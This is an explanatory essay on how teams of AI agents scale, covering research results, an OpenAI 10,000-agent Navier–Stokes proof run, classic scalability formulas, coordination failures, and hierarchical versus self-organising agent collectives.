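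Members of a team copy one another, so a team of 100 doesn't work like 100 independent attempts. In one run, six of eight teammates submitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team because good ideas spread quickly, but it can draw the members of a large team towards the same solution. Discussion similarly narrowed the range of ideas in the experiments by Chen, Tong and colleagues.

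There is less evidence against large teams than for small ones. Wang and colleagues ran each size above ten only one to five times. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so some of the loss may be due to a forum that didn't suit so many users. The advantage of small teams also depends on how they are organised. When teams of ten had one agent assign the work and collect the reports instead of using the forum, they scored lower on three tasks than agents working alone.

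All these comparisons also depend on a reliable check, in this case the program that scores the attempts.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a lone agent just needed more time. On the network task, its mean score rose from 52.0 after 6 hours to only 52.7 after 12. Two agents working together for 6 hours used the same number of agent-hours, and their mean was 5.4 points higher. This is good evidence that the second agent did more than speed up the work, but it covers only one task and a doubling of the time.

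The results differ when the comparison is made at equal cost. A team of ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one Qwen team. But for the price of five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, Wang and colleagues could run eight Qwen teams, and the best team scored 52.0, while the best GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 47.9. The Qwen teams won such comparisons on four of eight tasks. The prices aren't quite comparable, because Wang and colleagues priced Qwen by the computer time it used and GPT-5.6 Sol by the token, so any profit OpenAI makes raises the cost of its model.

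The stronger model's scores varied little between runs, so extra runs added little. With a third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams likewise gained least on tasks a single agent already did well. This agrees with the direction of Kim and colleagues' rule, if not its exact threshold.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The largest collective so far worked on a problem for which no single-agent result exists. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

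The run began on September 1 with an unreleased model and went through several stages:

1. OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, the set of questions to which this one belongs, and on some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, it asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and other groups to prove that they can break down.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). This took about 50 hours.
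3. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. During the effort it also replaced the model with a further trained version.
4. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, it used Codex, its coding agent, to merge the groups' insights into new instructions.
5. One of the groups guided in this way, with about 10,000 agents, found the proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents had started.

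GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People had chosen the problems, reassigned the agents and decided when to merge the insights, so the result doesn't show what 10,000 agents would do on their own. The design resembles the separate teams of Wang and colleagues, except that the groups could benefit from one another's work before the end.

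OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or about 48,000 tokens written for every message sent. An agent working for all 88 hours would have sent about three messages an hour. Most agents may have had less time. If the Euler group started at the beginning, the shift to Navier–Stokes came after about 50 hours, and each agent sent about seven messages an hour over the remaining 38.

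These averages are rough. "On the order of 10,000" could mean 5,000, which would double the figures per agent, and the totals may include groups that did not find the proof. The averages also don't show whether a few agents sent most of the messages. Coordination may have used more tokens than the ratio of 48,000 output tokens to one message suggests, because output tokens don't include reading. If hundreds of agents read the same message, reading it takes far more tokens in total than writing it.

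Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra. The share for Navier–Stokes would be about $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run, but the figure fits the company's own estimate of several million dollars, which Sébastien Bubeck gave in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

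Mathematicians believe that the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026, updated September 22). People still have to make sure that the statement the computer checked in Lean means the same as the original question. The manuscript is 166 pages long and hard to follow. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

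The agents also had strong earlier work to build on. Quanta Magazine explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to build a breakdown out of infinitely many layers, each a smooth flow. The OpenAI proof supplied the version they lacked, in which the outside force also stayed smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with a variety of AI models, were close behind. They had a computer-checked proof for a version of the Euler problem by August 22, and say they also have an unverified one for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. Two people with AI models evidently got most of the way to the result, and they have not announced using thousands of agents.

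Noam Brown, who works on collectives at OpenAI, mostly credits the strength of the new model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (quoted in Understanding AI). He also said he had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, he said, but OpenAI hadn't tried because such runs are so expensive.

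Brown is probably right that the model mattered most. With about 100 agents, the same project had already answered an open question about the Euler equations. But giving the model a percentage of the credit means little if the proof needed both a strong model and many agents. To separate their effects, OpenAI would have to run the new model with one agent, with 100 and with 1,000, and an older model with 10,000. It would also have to give the Euler result to every group or to none.

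One of these tests is impossible in its strict form. By the averages above, each agent wrote about 40 to 95 tokens a second, so a single agent would need between 40 and 100 years to write 130 billion tokens. A fair test could give the agent a few weeks and check whether it was still making progress, though the agent might fail for lack of time rather than ability.

### Which gains are more than speed

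A collective does something new if it gets further than the point where a single agent stops improving. The clearest evidence of this comes from small teams. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026), identical agents work in the same file system and post their findings, with evidence, in a shared log. Before starting on an approach, an agent has to claim a numbered folder that only one agent can create, so two agents don't take the same one by accident. A program scores their attempts, so each agent can see which of the other agents' ideas are worth adopting.

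Wang and colleagues note that these teams had at most five members and were compared with the best of the same number of agents working alone. Understanding AI describes what is apparently the same paper, by researchers at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley. It reports that the teams scored higher on certain benchmarks than individual agents with plenty of time and resources, and completed one task that a lone agent never finished. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress.

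The pair of agents beat one agent that had twice the time, which also suggests that collectives do more than finish sooner. So does Wang and colleagues' comparison, in which a team of ten scored higher than the best of ten separate agents on 8 of 12 tasks. Both sides had ten agents and 12 hours, so the teams' advantage must come from what the members told one another. Speed also doesn't fully explain Kim and colleagues' result on financial analysis, because the collective did better than a single agent with the same number of tokens. However, a single agent with a larger token budget might still have caught up.

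The evidence on large collectives, including the Opus 5.5 test, mostly supports a gain in speed. Nobody knows whether a smaller group would eventually have matched 1,024 agents on pandoc or 10,000 on Navier–Stokes. But if one agent would need decades to do the same work, the difference between speed and capability matters little in practice to anyone who wants the answer this year.

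## Why does each added agent bring less?

In Zhan and colleagues' results on pandoc, the first additional agents help a great deal and later ones much less. Computer engineers and managers of software projects described this common pattern with formulas decades ago. Part of the drop in benefit comes from the task itself and would remain even if agents never had to communicate. The rest comes from interactions between agents, and it can grow until an extra agent slows everyone down.

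### Steps that have to wait

Most jobs include some steps that nobody can share out, such as making a plan before anyone starts or putting the pieces together at the end. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that these steps limit what additional processors can do. If workers can split a share *p* of a job evenly and have to do the rest in sequence, *N* workers are faster than one by a factor of

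*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and agents can split 95 of those hours but one agent must do the other 5. Ten agents need 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, so they are 6.9 times as fast. A hundred agents need just under 6 hours (16.8 times as fast), and a thousand need 5.1 hours (19.6 times). The last 900 agents save only 51 minutes. The job can never take less than 5 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 20. If agents can split only half of the job, the speed-up never exceeds 2.

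These speed-ups match the effective numbers of voters at a correlation of 0.05. Shared errors limit a vote by the same formula that describes how indivisible steps limit a job, with the correlation in place of 1 − *p*.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the sequential steps always take 5% of the group's time and the rest of the work grows with the group, then *N* agents do 0.05 + 0.95*N* times as much work as one, so a hundred agents would do about 95 times as much. The 20-fold limit therefore restricts how soon a collective can finish one task far more than how much work it can do.

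*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five copies of the same model. Each team had to write 20 small Python functions for a mathematics library, an analysis of sales data or a drawing program. In the most parallel version of the task, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. In the mixed version, ten formed a chain in which each function needed the one before it. In the most serial version, the chain had 16 functions.

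In the first experiment, the software assigned the functions in advance. Teams gained the most speed on the parallel version, where they were typically about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, and almost none on the serial one. For the parallel version, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall from the formula, and teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 were not measurably below it.

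The order of these results supports the law, but the formula doesn't give the maximum possible speed-up here, because it assumes that the other agents wait while one does the sequential part. In this test, one agent could work through the chain while its teammates wrote the independent functions. With a chain of ten, two agents could in principle finish in half the time, a speed-up of 2, but the formula gives only 1.33. The teams therefore probably lost more time to coordination than the comparison with the formula suggests.

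### The number of links

"Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," Frederick Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing programmers. One of his reasons was that *n* people form

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

pairs, and each pair may have something to settle. The 45 pairs among ten agents grow to 49,995,000 among 10,000, so a thousand times as many agents have more than a million times as many links.

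Suppose each agent has to spend one minute of every hour on each of its colleagues. In a group of *n*, every agent then has 61 − *n* minutes left for the task. Ten agents together do 8.5 hours of work per hour. Thirty do 15.5 hours, the most a group of any size can do, and each spends nearly half its time on colleagues. With 61 agents, colleagues take up the whole hour and no work gets done.

Brooks's count gives the worst case, in which everyone has to deal with everyone else. Real collectives avoid most of these links. The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes effort exchanged 2.7 million messages. If each message had one recipient, fewer than 6% of the possible pairs exchanged one.

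Li, Gu and colleagues built something close to that worst case in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Up to eight agents took turns speaking for three rounds, and each one read the whole conversation before it replied. The first agent then read everything again and wrote the answer. With *n* agents, this adds up to 3*n*(3*n* + 1)/2 replies read, counting a reply each time it is read. The total is 21 for two agents and 300 for eight, so if all replies are equally long, four times as many agents do about 14 times as much reading.

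Accuracy often rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. On abstract algebra questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 61% with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Li and colleagues padded the conversations to the same length in this test, so longer input alone can't explain the fall. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the drop from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Llama-3.1-70B declined more clearly on logical reasoning, losing about 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may keep track of long discussions better.

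Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents. The agents had fixed roles, such as architect and engineer, and built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library catalogue. Token use per agent fell until the team had about eight members, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call this team size the efficient size.

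The total number of tokens rose throughout, however, so that size didn't use the fewest overall. The average per agent can fall because more agents share the same basic work. Suppose an application takes 64 units of work whatever the size of the team, and coordination adds *n*² units for *n* agents. The average per agent is 65 units for one agent, 16 for eight and 34 for 32, but the total is 65, 128 and 1,088. One agent uses the least work in total, so a larger team would be worth using only if it built a better application or finished sooner. Wu and colleagues didn't measure quality or speed at the different sizes, so their results don't show which size a developer should prefer.

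They also designed a team with few links, in which an orchestrator handles most of the communication. It completed 85.7% of the required functions, compared with 82.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code. It used about the same number of tokens but took 34% longer. Evidently, having fewer links doesn't guarantee that a team will use fewer tokens or finish sooner.

### When more agents slow the whole down

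Under Amdahl's law, another agent may be useless but never does harm. Neil Gunther, who studied the performance of computer systems, added a term for harm in his universal scalability law. It gives the throughput of *N* workers compared with one as

*C*(*N*) = *N* / (1 + *α*(*N* − 1) + *βN*(*N* − 1))

The coefficient *α* measures waiting, as when only one agent at a time can change a file or when everyone needs the orchestrator's next decision. *β* measures the work of keeping each pair of agents consistent. When one agent changes something, others have to read the change and may have to redo their own work. If *β* is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with *α* = 1 − *p*. Any positive *β* makes the last term eventually grow faster than *N*, so throughput peaks at *N* = √((1 − *α*)/*β*).

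The following values are only illustrative. They all assume *α* = 0.05.

| Agents | Throughput at *β* = 0 | at *β* = 0.00001 | at *β* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 16.5 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 16.4 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 6.7 | 0.95 |

At *β* = 0.0001, throughput peaks near 97 agents at about 14 times that of one agent. A thousand agents get less done than ten, and 10,000 less than one. The three columns are indistinguishable at ten agents, so a developer could not predict this decline from a small trial.

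The formula doesn't show where the peak lies for any real collective. Depending on *β*, the peak could be at ten agents or at ten thousand, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave Gunther's law to future work. On pandoc, 1,024 agents still scored higher than 128, so adding agents hadn't started to lower the score.

Even very small teams can do worse than one agent, though. In their second experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues let the agents choose their own functions. The median team then worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with assigned work. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents edited the same file at once, overwrote one another's functions, or began a function before the ones it depended on existed. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two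 decimal places and another to three.

Some of the communication was useless. In a run with assigned work, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, and several just congratulated the agent that was still working. When agents chose their own work, larger teams used more tokens but were no faster. The true result for these teams is probably worse than published, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the time limit, and all 91 retries were for teams that chose their own work. These teams did wait less for slow members (a median of 1.4 seconds per round instead of 2.6), since a free agent could pick up whatever remained.

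The Minecraft trial is an informal example. Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation. Tom's Hardware reports that zombies killed many of them on the first night, after which the agents dropped many of their ambitious projects and became cautious and bureaucratic. The testers thought they had seen similar behaviour in coding agents. But appointing someone to handle a single piece of bone meal took only 44 of the 9,000 agent-minutes, or about half a percent. The testers list the effect of group size as an open question.

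### Conflicting edits and duplicated work

Programmers usually prevent collisions by giving each agent its own copy of the code and merging the copies afterwards. But two changes that each work alone can still fail when combined. For example, one agent may write code that gives a function two inputs while another changes the function to require three.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a system in which all agents work in one copy of the files. STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. It saves an agent's change only if none of the files that agent read have changed since. Otherwise, the agent receives the new version and tries again. Agents also leave a short comment above each block of code to explain its purpose.

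Liu and colleagues tested STORM on 16 Python libraries whose working code was missing. An orchestrator running Claude Sonnet 4.6 divided the work among engineer agents running the same model.

| Maximum number of engineers | Share of all tests passed | Average share per library | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 71% | $199 |
| 4 | 46% | 83% | $292 |
| 8 | 70% | 87% | $429 |

The team kept improving up to eight engineers, and the cost per percentage point of tests passed rose only from about $5 to $6. The whole set took about 13 hours at every team size, so the extra engineers completed more work in the same time. However, each engineer could take up to 80 steps on a task, so a larger team could also use more computation. A single agent passed 21% of the tests, but it had only 100 steps in all and might have passed many more with a higher limit.

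Detecting conflicts early also seems to help less than STORM's design suggests. With four engineers, STORM passed 46.2% of the tests, while a system with separate copies passed 24.6%. When Liu and colleagues removed the comments but kept the conflict check, STORM passed only 26.6%. Most of the gain on this measure therefore depended on agents knowing what the others intended.

The team of eight engineers showed signs of crowding. The share of first tasks that overlapped with another engineer's files rose from 22% with four engineers to 35% with eight, and the share of submissions that the orchestrator accepted fell from 81% to 67%. By these figures, it accepted about 4.9 submissions per run from four engineers and 6.9 from eight, so doubling the number of engineers increased accepted submissions by about 40%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the remaining limit is how well the orchestrator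 can divide the task. Dividing a task can even make the result worse. On chardet, a library that detects how a text is encoded, one agent passed 99.7% of the tests and the team of four passed 22.1%.

Hundreds of agents can create conflicts faster than anyone resolves them. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares an old and a new version of Cursor's system on the task of rebuilding the database SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both versions used the same model, Grok 4.5. The old version saved 68,000 changes in about two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, had 7,771 of those conflicts. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours.

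The old version's planning agents also duplicated work because they were unaware of one another, creating three separate packages for handling SQL, the database query language. In runs with another pair of models, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

Cursor had changed several things at once. A neutral agent now resolved merge conflicts, the software blocked oversized files until another agent had split them up, and planners recorded their decisions in shared documents. The comparison is Cursor's own and doesn't separate the effects of these changes. But because the task and the model were the same, it shows that most of the conflicts came from how the agents worked together.

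### What gets lost in messages

An agent that doesn't read everything has to rely on summaries. An orchestrator that fills a context window of one million tokens with reports can read 10,000 tokens from each of 100 agents, but only 100 tokens, or about 75 words, from each of 10,000 agents. For an average agent in the Navier–Stokes run, a 100-token report would keep about one token in 130,000.

Summaries also hide how certain a claim is. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this problem in AI Village, a long-running public experiment in which AI agents work together. An agent that still has its record of actions can often check a doubtful claim. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent treats it as a fact. If the conclusion was made up, other agents may build on it.

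Failures of communication are common, but failures caused by a system's instructions and design are more common. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types. Its collection has 1,642 records of runs from seven systems, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count based on a smaller set of just over 200 records, in which about 42% of failures came from the system's instructions and design, 37% from misalignment between agents, and 21% from missing or faulty checks.

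The misalignment failures described in *LumiMAS* (2025) include withholding information another agent needs, ignoring what another agent said, and restarting a conversation and losing its context. Other types of failure appear when agents have private information and work for different people. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists one, "undiscovered capability", that has no counterpart in the earlier scheme.

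The shares show where failures occurred but not whether failures become more frequent as a group grows. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes, Cemri and colleagues argued that better models alone won't remove all 14 types of failure, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organisation. Cursor's results fit this view, since the same model did far better under new rules.

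### Which losses better tools can remove

Tools can save much of the time agents lose to conflicting edits, duplicated work and needless reading, which lowers *β* in Gunther's formula. With the illustrative values above, reducing *β* to a tenth moves the peak from 97 agents to 308. But the highest throughput rises only from 14.4 to 17.8 times one agent's, because the sequential steps still limit it to 20. Halving *α* instead leaves the peak near 100 agents and raises the throughput there to 22.4. Once coordination takes fairly little time, a developer gains more by finding new ways to split the task than by reducing that time further.

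Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an example from early 2026, in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. There was no orchestrator, so each agent reserved a task by creating a small text file. If a second agent tried to reserve the same task, the software made it choose a different one. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

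This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That was a single task, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, and sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an existing compiler he knew to be reliable. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the randomly chosen files. The agents were still building one compiler for one kernel, but the test let them divide the search for bugs, with different agents looking for different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were combined, and Carlini needed another method to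 find those pairs. His solution also depended on having a program that already did the job correctly, which a team working on something new wouldn't have.

The rules around a task can also create delays that seem inherent to the task. In one of Mieczkowski and colleagues' runs, a Claude agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was waiting for function 5, although the code for functions 6 to 16 was already written and passing its tests. The software blocked agents from claiming a function until the earlier ones were marked "complete". A different rule could have avoided most of that wait.

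Other dependencies can't be avoided this way. If the result of one experiment determines which experiment to run next, a second agent can prepare for several outcomes, but it can't know which preparation will be useful. In Yang and Shi's customer-service test, the agents had to wait for the customer's next message, however well they coordinated.

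## Can hierarchy or self-organisation lower the cost of coordination?

Better tools make each exchange between agents take less work. A collective can also reduce the number of exchanges by changing who has to deal with whom. Economists studied how companies could do this long before language models existed, and their usual answer was a hierarchy. Recent experiments with AI agents have tried both hierarchies and groups with nobody in charge.

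### Organisation theory

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's team theory of 1972 deals with people who share one goal but know different things. It values a way of sharing information by how much it benefits the team, minus the time and other resources it uses, as Zarov, Course and colleagues explain in *Avalon-M1* (2026). Suppose an agent is about to write code that calls a colleague's function. It has a one-in-five chance of guessing the function's inputs wrong, and a wrong guess takes an hour to fix. Asking first saves an average of 12 minutes of fixing, so it is worthwhile only if the question and answer take less than 12 minutes of the two agents' combined time. Team theory fits copies of a model that all work towards the same goal better than it fits employees, who also have goals of their own.

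In 1993, Radner described managers as processors that combine information in parallel. Suppose, for example, that a team has to add 64 numbers, and a worker needs one minute to add a number to a running total. The workers divide the numbers equally, and each adds up their share. One worker can then add all the subtotals together. Alternatively, half the workers can each add a colleague's subtotal to their own, then half of those can do the same, and so on until one total remains.

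| Workers | Minutes if one worker collects the subtotals | Minutes if workers combine them in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 15 | 11 |
| 16 | 19 | 8 |
| 32 | 33 | 7 |
| 64 | 64 | 7 |

With a single collector, 64 workers take as long as one. Combining results in pairs, as a tree, avoids this bottleneck, but going from 16 workers to 64 saves only a minute. According to Zarov and colleagues, Radner similarly found that, in general, efficient networks are hierarchical and extra processors reduce the delay by less and less because some of them have to combine partial results.

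A tree of *n* agents also has only *n* − 1 links, so 10,000 agents need 9,999 links instead of the nearly 50 million needed to connect every pair. But messages can take longer to arrive. If each manager in such a tree has about 100 subordinates, a message between workers in different branches passes through three managers. Each manager adds a wait, since agents usually read new messages only between steps.

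A tree also loses detail in work such as software, where a report, unlike a subtotal, doesn't contain everything the next worker needs. If each level passes on a tenth of the text it receives, three levels pass on a thousandth. The agent at the top can't read any more than it could without a tree. With 10,000 workers, a context window of one million tokens still has room for only about 100 tokens on each. However, each manager can read much longer reports from its own workers and choose what to pass on. If a manager fails to recognise that something is important and leaves it out, the agent at the top never receives it.

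Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont (1994) weighed the time each communication link takes against the gains from specialisation. In their model too, the best network is often a hierarchy in which the others' information passes through one agent. Copies of one model don't have different skills, but they can specialise by reading different things. Four agents can read a 200,000-token manual in about a quarter of the time if each reads a quarter of it. Splitting the reading helps if each agent's work depends mostly on its own quarter. If every agent needs the whole manual, they have to tell one another so much that each might as well read all of it.

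Agents can often specialise in more than one way. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs for medical diagnosis. Developers can give each agent a field of medicine, which lets the system consult the experts a case needs. Or they can give each agent a step in a fixed procedure, which makes mistakes easier to trace.

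### Agents trained to work as a company

Zarov and colleagues at General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model called Avalon-M1-Mini to work in small companies of its own copies. An orchestrator, which they call the CEO, reads the task, decides what roles it needs and hires specialists. The agents share files, an archive for longer documents and a message board. Each agent can also read everything a colleague has read or written.

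Training ran for 200 steps and used 147 kinds of task, such as rebuilding a program in another programming language or betting on a season of football. The maximum number of specialists varied between runs, from zero to eight. All agents in a run received the same reward, based on what they had achieved together by a deadline. The deadline rose from two hours to just over five during training. Without a deadline, the agents would have had no reason to prefer working in parallel.

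Zarov and colleagues compare two formulas for the share of time that goes to coordination. Each link takes up a share *c* of an agent's time. If all *n* agents talk to one another, the share is

*c*(*n* − 1)

In a tree, the *n* − 1 links have 2(*n* − 1) ends, spread over *n* agents, so the average share is

2*c*(*n* − 1)/*n*

This average stays below 2*c* however large the tree becomes. If *c* is 5%, agents who all talk to one another spend 40% of their time on coordination in a group of nine, and all of it in a group of 21. In a tree, the average is 8.9% with nine agents and 9.5% with 21. But a manager can be overloaded even when the average is low. An agent that deals with all the others directly has *n* − 1 links and spends all its time on coordination once there are 21 agents, so a larger tree needs more levels.

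Towards the end of training, coordination on 21 long tasks took up 12% of working time when the company could hire one specialist, 27% with four and 30% with eight. The tree formula fits these results well with *c* at about 16%, while the other formula fits worse than a flat line.

The agents may not have formed a tree, despite the good fit. Specialists spent no more than about 3% of their time with the CEO, whatever the size of the team. They spent more time on one another as teams grew, about 6% when the limit was two specialists and 12% when it was five to eight. Zarov and colleagues also warn that the comparison depends on counting use of the archive as coordination.

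Agents read each other's public records in place of many private conversations. The number of pairs that exchanged direct messages grew in proportion to the number of specialists, not to its square. But the number of times agents read a colleague's record grew almost as the square (with an exponent of 1.87), so there were about 49 times as many of these reads with eight specialists as with one.

### Leads who build

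The CEOs gradually began to hire middle managers. In the software tasks, the share of new hires with the title of lead engineer rose from about 1% during the first 80 training steps to 11% at the end. Specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as another colleague's. The CEO also read it far more often than anyone else's.

Unlike Radner's managers, the leads built software themselves. They made twice as many tool calls for building as other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the others. A lead typically wrote the core of the program while others tested, reviewed or extended it. The CEO could follow the project by reading the lead's record, so the lead didn't have to write many summaries. This resembles the "surgical team" in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where one programmer does the central work and the others support it. Brooks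 credited the idea to Harlan Mills.

It is unclear how much the leads improved the results. Runs with moderate coordination (5–15% of working time in small teams and 15–20% in larger ones) scored best, as team theory would predict. But harder tasks may cause both more coordination and lower scores. The agents also did not design the structure entirely on their own, since the software gave every company a CEO and, during training, penalised companies that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed.

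Learning to work in this structure seems to matter. Across 16 tests, a company of up to eight specialists scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than Avalon-M1-Mini working alone. In the same software, two models without this training scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower as companies than alone, though this may be because they struggled with unfamiliar tools.

With output tokens matched, a single Avalon agent recovered about four-fifths of the company's advantage on the tests where the company was ahead. It took an estimated three times as long as the company, assuming a fixed writing speed. The company's clearest benefit was therefore speed. But in a test with fixed research times, companies did worse than one agent when they had three minutes, because hiring and planning used up part of the time. They did better than one agent when they had longer.

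Zarov and colleagues found that output, measured in lines of code, grew more slowly than the team. It grew as *N*^0.41, where *N* is the number of specialists, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much code as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed target, such as copying an existing library.

These exponents are a poor guide to larger collectives. *N* leaves out the CEO, who contributes even in the smallest team. Going from one specialist to eight means going from two agents to nine, so if every agent contributed equally, output would grow 4.5-fold and the exponent would appear to be about 0.73, not 1. This explains only part of the slow growth. Zarov and colleagues also point out that such an analysis normally compares sizes that differ by several factors of ten. Lines of code are a doubtful measure of progress, since Cursor's better-organised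 agents built the same database engine with less than a sixth of the code.

### Working without an orchestrator

Agensh, the system that Zhan and colleagues ran with up to 1,024 agents, has no CEO that could become a bottleneck. Every agent gets the same instructions, apart from its own name, and repeats five steps:

1. It reads the goal, the current state of the work and what its peers have found.
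2. It chooses a sub-task and announces its claim.
3. It works on its own copy of the code and posts findings that could help others.
4. It tests its program against the original.
5. It merges its changes into the common version, resolves any conflicts and posts a short summary, then starts again.

Three shared services support this loop. The workspace holds the code and its history. A message service has a common channel for announcements and direct messages for urgent matters, such as when two agents are about to edit the same thing. The "shared context" is a searchable log of notes, mostly limited to 100 characters, each with a label such as FACT, CLAIM or FAIL. The instructions call FAIL notes the most valuable because they stop other agents from repeating a failed attempt.

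The agents scored higher as their number grew, although the gains shrank. Zhan and colleagues describe how the agents' cooperation changed. When 8 agents were rebuilding the molecular simulation program GROMACS, they agreed on how modules would connect and then wrote them separately. When 32 were working on the PHP programming language, several approved a change, but after another agent found a case in which it failed, they withdrew their approval until the author had fixed it.

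With 128 agents, some began choosing reviewers with relevant experience and returning to them later. Two agents on the pandoc task agreed on a procedure for testing and merging code, which others then adopted. After some failures, they changed it so that the reviewer handled the whole merge. With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with code to merge could ask a few of them at once, give the job to the first that replied and cancel the other requests. If an agent failed at a task, another with the same expertise could take over.

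These examples from the records don't measure how often each kind of cooperation occurred, but they show agents creating new roles that nobody had assigned. The researchers still provided some central direction. They wrote the five steps, reminded idle agents to keep working and, 45 minutes before the end, told everyone to stop adding features and merge what they had.

They also started the agents gradually, one every 30 seconds in the first hour and one every 3 seconds after that, to keep them from all claiming the same work. The last of 1,024 agents started about an hour and three-quarters into the six-hour run, so the whole group had at most about 4,840 agent-hours, rather than the 6,144 it would have had if all the agents had started at once. When the group of 128 passed 30% of the pandoc tests at the half-hour check, only about 60 of its agents had started. They had used about 15 agent-hours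 by then, so the early gains took less agent time than the size of the group suggests.

Even without an orchestrator, agents still have to read each other's notes. Agensh sends every new note in the log to all the other agents. If each of 1,024 agents posted five 100-character notes an hour, at about 25 tokens per note, every agent would receive more than 5,000 notes an hour, or about 128,000 tokens. That is nearly half of the 272,000 tokens each agent could take in at once. With eight agents posting at the same rate, each would receive only 35 notes an hour. In this respect, Agensh still connects every agent to every other agent and aims to use very few tokens for each connection.

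Agents can also appoint their own middle managers when none are assigned. Zarov and colleagues describe a test from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card in which a lead and 99 helpers had only messaging tools to organise themselves. On tasks that involved translating mathematics into Lean, about a dozen helpers became sub-leads, or about one for every seven of the remaining helpers. On a task about a knowledge base, the same model kept a flat structure. The tasks may explain the difference, because a formal proof has many steps that depend on one another, while agents may be able to work on separate entries in a knowledge base with little discussion.

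### Coordination through shared work

An ant that finds food leaves a scent trail on its way back, and other ants follow the trail and strengthen it. Biologists call this stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared environment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists shared documents, code repositories and task queues as equivalents for language models. An agent that sees a failing test can fix it without knowing who wrote the test, and the next agent sees that it now passes.

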